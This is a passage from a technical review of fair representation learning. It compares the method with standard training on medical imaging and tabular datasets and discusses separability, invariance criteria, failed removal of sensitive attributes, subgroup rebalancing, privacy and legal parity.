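Earlier benchmarks had also found no consistent gain over ERM, and some had found *levelling down*, in which a method makes groups more equal by making some or all of them worse off. In their 2023 paper on separability, Jones and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues in which bias-reduction methods worsened performance for every group on everyday images. Jones and Glocker argue that withholding information can help only if its predictive value is spurious and will disappear at test time. This holds with unlimited data, but the linear example shows a small exception when data are scarce.

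These results fit the futility argument, but they don't show that ERM encoded nothing. If a network encodes sex in directions that its last layer doesn't use, removing that information would also leave accuracy unchanged. The results are also weak evidence about underfitting, because Jones and colleagues chose settings that let training converge on every dataset. Training stopped after at most 50 passes through the data, or earlier if the AUC of the worse-off group had not improved for five passes.

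The exception for scarce data should be clearest in PAPILA, which has 420 images of 210 patients' eyes. Of these images, 294 are for training. FRL brought no clear gain there for either sex or age, but the dataset is too small for anything but a large gain to show, and a 5% reduction in error would go unnoticed. The test set has 84 images, so one image changes accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The validation set has 42 images, of which only three or four would come from ill men, and the decision about when to stop training depended on them.

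### Small datasets or low separability?

FRL lowered accuracy most in the combinations with the lowest separability. Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute is hard to detect, the features that reveal it may be more entangled with the task features, so removing them lowers accuracy more. Small datasets are another possible explanation, because an adversary trained on few images may learn chance patterns and cause the main network to discard useful features.

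The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because its larger datasets also tend to have higher separability. All six X-ray combinations have a separability of at least 0.92 and more than 76,000 training images, while the other five have a separability below 0.9 and fewer than 13,000 images. Among the 47 pairs of combinations from different datasets, the larger dataset has the higher separability in 42. The studies of sex in eye photographs suggest that measured separability also depends on dataset size.

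Comparing sex with age within PAPILA or HAM10000 keeps dataset size constant, but this allows only two comparisons, and in both datasets disease rates differ far more by age than by sex. Training on random samples of a few hundred CheXpert images, where sex would still be easy to see, would be a better test.

### Biased training data

Jones and colleagues created the biased versions by altering the images of ill patients in one group. They blurred half the images (a presentation disparity), dropped half (a prevalence disparity) or relabelled half as healthy (an annotation disparity). They then tested the networks on unaltered data.

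Fair representation learning (FRL) clearly beat standard training (empirical risk minimization, ERM) only for presentation disparities with an attribute that was easy to detect, and the gain went to the disadvantaged group. FRL brought little benefit for the other two kinds of bias. When the attribute was hard to detect, FRL lowered accuracy for both groups.

Part of the reason may be that ERM does little harm when the networks it trains can't distinguish the groups. Jones and colleagues (2023) relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, and accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with a separability below 0.9. The networks seem to have learned one rule for everyone, mostly from correct labels, so FRL had little to correct.

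### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Parikh and colleagues distinguish two goals for FRL. *Marginal invariance* requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group:

p(r | a) = p(r)

*Class-conditional invariance* requires this only among people with the same label:

p(r | y, a) = p(r | y)

Marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity, meaning that the groups have equal rates of positive predictions. Class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, meaning that the groups have the same true positive and false positive rates.

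They compared the two on five tabular datasets (Adult, a Dutch census, US crime data, Taiwanese credit data and COMPAS) and two CheXpert tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart. In the main comparison, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate of positives, which widened the difference between the groups. The table shows three of the seven tasks, with sex as the attribute. The last two columns show how far the groups are from demographic parity and from equalized odds.

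| Task | Training | Task AUC | Best probe for sex (AUC) | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | ERM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
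| Edema | ERM | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On Adult, marginal invariance lowered the task AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. In this version of Adult, 6% of the women and 31% of the men have high incomes, so sex is clearly informative about income, and the base-rate bound makes some loss unavoidable. The loss on edema was much smaller. The rates there differ less (about 20% for women and 31% for men), and the method also removed less of the information about sex.

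Class-conditional invariance reduced accuracy only slightly, but it can hide real differences among people with the same label. Suppose the ill women in a dataset tend to have more advanced disease than the ill men. Aligning the two groups then gives a woman with advanced disease the same representation as a man with moderate disease. Class-conditional invariance also made the predicted risks less accurate within each group. On the Adult dataset, the gap between the average prediction and the true rate differed between the sexes by 15 percentage points, up from 2.

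When a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, class-conditional invariance still holds but marginal invariance does not, because marginal invariance depends on the proportion of patients in each group who are ill.

### What ERM encodes when the groups have equal rates

Parikh and colleagues also tested a case where the attribute is closer to uninformative, by removing examples until positive labels were equally common in both groups. The best probe still predicted sex from the ERM representation with an AUC of 0.74 in the Dutch census, and race with an AUC of 0.64 in COMPAS. In the Taiwanese credit data, where 21% of women and 24% of men default even without adjustment, the AUC for sex was 0.62.

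If a representation recorded only the correct label, a probe would have an AUC of 0.50 when the rates are equal and 0.71 in the version of the Dutch census with the widened gap, where the rates are 20% and 62%. If ERM encoded sex mainly because the rates differed, equalizing them should have lowered the probe's AUC a lot, but it fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

Equal rates don't guarantee unbiased data, as the heart example showed. The Dutch models also used household position and economic status, which may help predict occupation and differ between men and women, so even a compact representation could reveal sex. But ERM probably kept more information about sex than the task needed. In the condition shown in the table, class-conditional training lowered the AUC for predicting sex among people with the same label from 0.77 to 0.56, while the task AUC fell by only 0.01.

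Stronger encoding also didn't mean more unequal predictions. With equal rates, ERM's share of positive predictions differed by 3 percentage points between the sexes in the Dutch census and by 14 points between the racial groups in COMPAS, where the attribute was harder to recover.

In 2023, Jones and colleagues reached a different conclusion about ERM, that networks trained on unbiased data don't appear to exploit sensitive information. They froze networks trained on the original medical labels and retrained the last layer to predict a sensitive attribute. They found no significant association between how visible the attribute was in the images and how well this probe recovered it, but they did find one for networks trained on deliberately mislabelled data.

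The absence of a trend across eleven combinations is weak support for the compactness assumption, because eleven are few for detecting a trend. It also doesn't mean that every AUC was near 0.5. Glocker and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues both found AUCs above 0.9 for sex in CheXpert.

### How often removal fails

Fair representation learning can't work as intended if sensitive information stays in the representation. Parikh and colleagues tried 38 configurations of removal methods on the edema task, with one random start each. Probes predicted sex from the representation learned by standard training (ERM) with an AUC of 0.96. Only 9 configurations brought the AUC close enough to chance to meet the study's criterion on the test data.

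Most of those nine had other problems. Three relied on added noise, and the probe could recover sex again when given averaged or repeated copies of the representation. Three others lowered the task AUC from 0.84 to about 0.75, and one failed the same criterion on a second set of data. The remaining two reduced the representation to two numbers, and their task AUCs were below 0.82. A model that gave every patient the same output also met the criterion, so a probe result means little without the task result.

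After standard adversarial training, sex could still be predicted with an AUC of about 0.95 on both X-ray tasks. Jones and colleagues also used adversarial training in their benchmark. They made sure that the adversary was no more accurate than guessing the larger group, but a new probe trained afterwards might have recovered more. Some of their FRL networks may therefore have kept much of the information about the attribute, and part of the accuracy loss may come from adversarial training itself rather than from missing information.

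*10 Years of Fair Representations* reports similar failures on a much larger scale, with 225,000 models fitted and another 110,000 in an automated search for classifiers that could recover the attribute from supposedly fair representations. Methods that use deterministic networks and full-precision numbers had serious trouble removing the attribute. This agrees with Goldfeld and colleagues' finding that such networks may discard almost nothing.

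Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from FRL because it had not removed all the sensitive information. A mild constraint may act as a regularizer, while full removal would destroy useful information. If so, the exception that Jones and colleagues allow would justify weakening the encoding of an attribute, but not trying to remove it entirely.

### Choosing a remedy by its cause

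If a model uses an attribute that it doesn't need, the best remedy depends on why.

| Cause | Direct remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early, or the weight penalty is too strong | Train longer or weaken the penalty | Makes a model rely more on an attribute that really is informative |
| The sample is small | Collect more data | Doesn't help if the attribute is redundant and the loss favors large margins |
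| The loss favors large margins | Use a margin-control loss, or break the link between attribute and label | Improved the worst-off groups in tests but left many errors |
| The images or measurements are poor | Improve them | Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help |
| One group has worse labels | Relabel by a consistent standard | Requires a standard that people trust |
| The network encoded the attribute before training but doesn't use it | None needed for accuracy | The information is still there for anyone who receives the representation |

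Some of these remedies conflict. In the two-feature example, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 raises the weight of a redundant attribute from 0 to 0.13. But if the features are independent, the same penalty roughly halves the weight that an irrelevant attribute gets by chance in a small sample. Weakening the penalty therefore reduces the first weight but increases the second. A developer can find out which problem matters more by retraining on new samples, since only a chance weight tends to change sign.

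When one group has poor labels, an alternative to hiding the group from the model is to use it during training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that outline objects in images, where annotators may draw looser boundaries for some groups than for others. The paper's network receives each person's group during training and learns a separate annotation style for each group. When it makes predictions, it applies the style of a trusted reference group to everyone, so it no longer needs to know the person's group. The method depends on choosing the right reference group.

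### When rebalancing helps

Developers often try to make a model fairer by training it on equal numbers of people from each group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when this makes a difference. They fine-tuned models on colored digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

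The effect varied widely. On MIMIC, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data included no images from that source. A group's share of the earlier training data did not consistently predict how much it would benefit, and neither did its initial performance or its balance of labels.

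Alloula and colleagues propose the *latent separation hypothesis*, which holds that a group's share matters more when the pretrained model represents the groups differently. They prove a related bound for two models that use the same frozen representation but train their last layers on different mixes of groups:

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) are the two models' accuracies for group a, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies. The number ε is an upper bound on how much the groups' representations differ among people with the same label, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If ε is 0.02 and the models' overall accuracies differ by 1 point, their accuracies for any group differ by at most 5 points.

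This bound holds only if the label is equally common in both groups. Suppose everyone has the same representation, so ε is 0, and 80% of men and 20% of women are ill. A last layer trained only on men predicts that everyone is ill, and one trained only on women predicts that everyone is healthy. If half of the patients are men, both models are right half the time overall, so the bound is 0. But the first model is right for 80% of men and the second for only 20%. The problem doesn't arise if the attribute is independent of the label. It also disappears with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for ill and healthy people, which Alloula and colleagues report in their experiments.

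In their experiments, greater separation between groups went with greater sensitivity to a group's share of the data, including when they trained whole networks from scratch. They also fine-tuned two large models that other researchers had pretrained on more than a million images each. Balancing the X-rays by gender or race had little effect, while balancing them by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When they reduced separation directly during pretraining, sensitivity also fell, though it was already small.

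However, balance may not matter even when encoding is strong. In the edema network of Parikh and colleagues, a probe could tell men from women with the same diagnosis at an AUC of 0.98. This implies that ε is at least about 0.8, so the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. The share of men and women may still make no difference if the last layer doesn't use the directions that encode sex.

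Balancing group sizes also does not by itself break a link between an attribute and the label. With equal numbers of older and younger patients, age would still be correlated with malignancy at the first skin clinic. To break that link, the developer would have to give both age groups the same share of malignant lesions, by discarding images or changing their weights. If an attribute is already independent of the label in the population, this removes only a chance correlation, and discarding images may do more harm than good.

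### Reasons to remove the attribute anyway

The strongest case for removing sensitive information is privacy, which doesn't depend on accuracy. A hospital may want to share its representations with other researchers without revealing patients' sex or race, whether or not the original classifier used those attributes. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) shows that privacy and fairness are closely related, because perfect privacy and perfect demographic parity both require a representation that is independent of the attribute. If the attribute is independent of the task features, a method can remove it without losing any information about the disease.

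Zemel and colleagues also intended FRL for sharing representations. Luo and colleagues limit disparity in every later prediction for the same reason, since whoever builds a representation may not know what others will use it for. An attribute that is useless for one task may be informative for another. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) object that researchers mostly test FRL on the single task used in training. This rewards methods that discard all information irrelevant to that task, including what later users might need.

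Failed removal is a more serious problem for privacy than for accuracy. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones used to hide it. If recipients need only one prediction, sending them that prediction without the representation is safer. In the edema network, the best probe for sex among patients with the same diagnosis fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.61 when given only the disease score.

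Another reason to remove a sensitive attribute is that the population is expected to change. A model that still uses a redundant attribute can do well on IID data and fail badly when the correlation reverses, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Removal might prevent this, but the developer has to know which relation will change. In the medical benchmark, removal helped mainly with one of three kinds of bias. If disease rates differ between groups, class-conditional removal is usually better than marginal removal, which also discards information about the disease.

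Finally, a legal rule may require parity. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* traces common fairness measures to disparate impact, a legal concept in several countries that concerns unequal outcomes between groups. Where a rule requires equal rates of positive decisions, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. Marginal invariance would guarantee equal rates, but it is stricter than necessary. Parikh and colleagues point out that parity at one decision threshold requires only equal rates of positive predictions, not identical representations.

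A developer could therefore leave the representation unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group. But this requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, and the developer may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) criticizes fairness research for often assuming that such data are available. FRL needs people's groups only during training, which gives it a practical advantage when that information is unavailable afterwards.
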